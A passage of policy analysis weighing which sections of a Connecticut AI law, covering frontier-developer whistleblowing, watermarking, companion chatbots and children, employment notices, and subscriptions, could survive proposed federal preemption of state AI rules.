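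The rules on frontier developers are the most exposed to federal preemption. Trahan's office wrote that whistleblower protections "belong and can be better implemented at the federal level", and the June draft includes its own, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The narrower FRONTIER Act may leave more of section 2 in place. Its sponsors say it would set a uniform standard for transparency, auditing and reporting of catastrophic risk. That standard could cover the anonymous reporting channel, but perhaps not the ban on policies that allow retaliation.

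Provenance data is also vulnerable, because Trahan's office listed part of California's watermarking law among those the June draft would override.

The rules on children and chatbots have much better political protection. In his 2025 order, Trump told his advisers not to propose overriding lawful state AI laws on child safety. That protection is less certain under the March framework. It would preserve "generally applicable" laws that protect children, but a company could argue that section 6 does not qualify because it applies only to AI companions. The White House also asked Congress to avoid "ambiguous standards about permissible content", which fairly describes section 6's ban on "inappropriate emotional dependence". The suicide protocol in section 5 protects adults as well, so an exception for child safety might cover only part of it.

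Employment notices mostly concern how businesses use AI, which the June draft leaves to the states. But the White House would stop states from unduly burdening the use of AI for anything that would be lawful without AI. An employer can rank résumés by hand without notifying anyone, so it could object to a notice that is required only when software ranks them. Tong could answer that a short written notice is not an undue burden.

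The subscription rule and the discrimination amendments look safest, because the rule covers the terms on which companies sell a product to Connecticut residents, and the amendments mainly stop employers from using software as an excuse under a law that applies to everyone.

Both proposals would also leave Tong's general consumer protection powers largely intact, so he could still use CUTPA if Congress overrode the chatbot rules.
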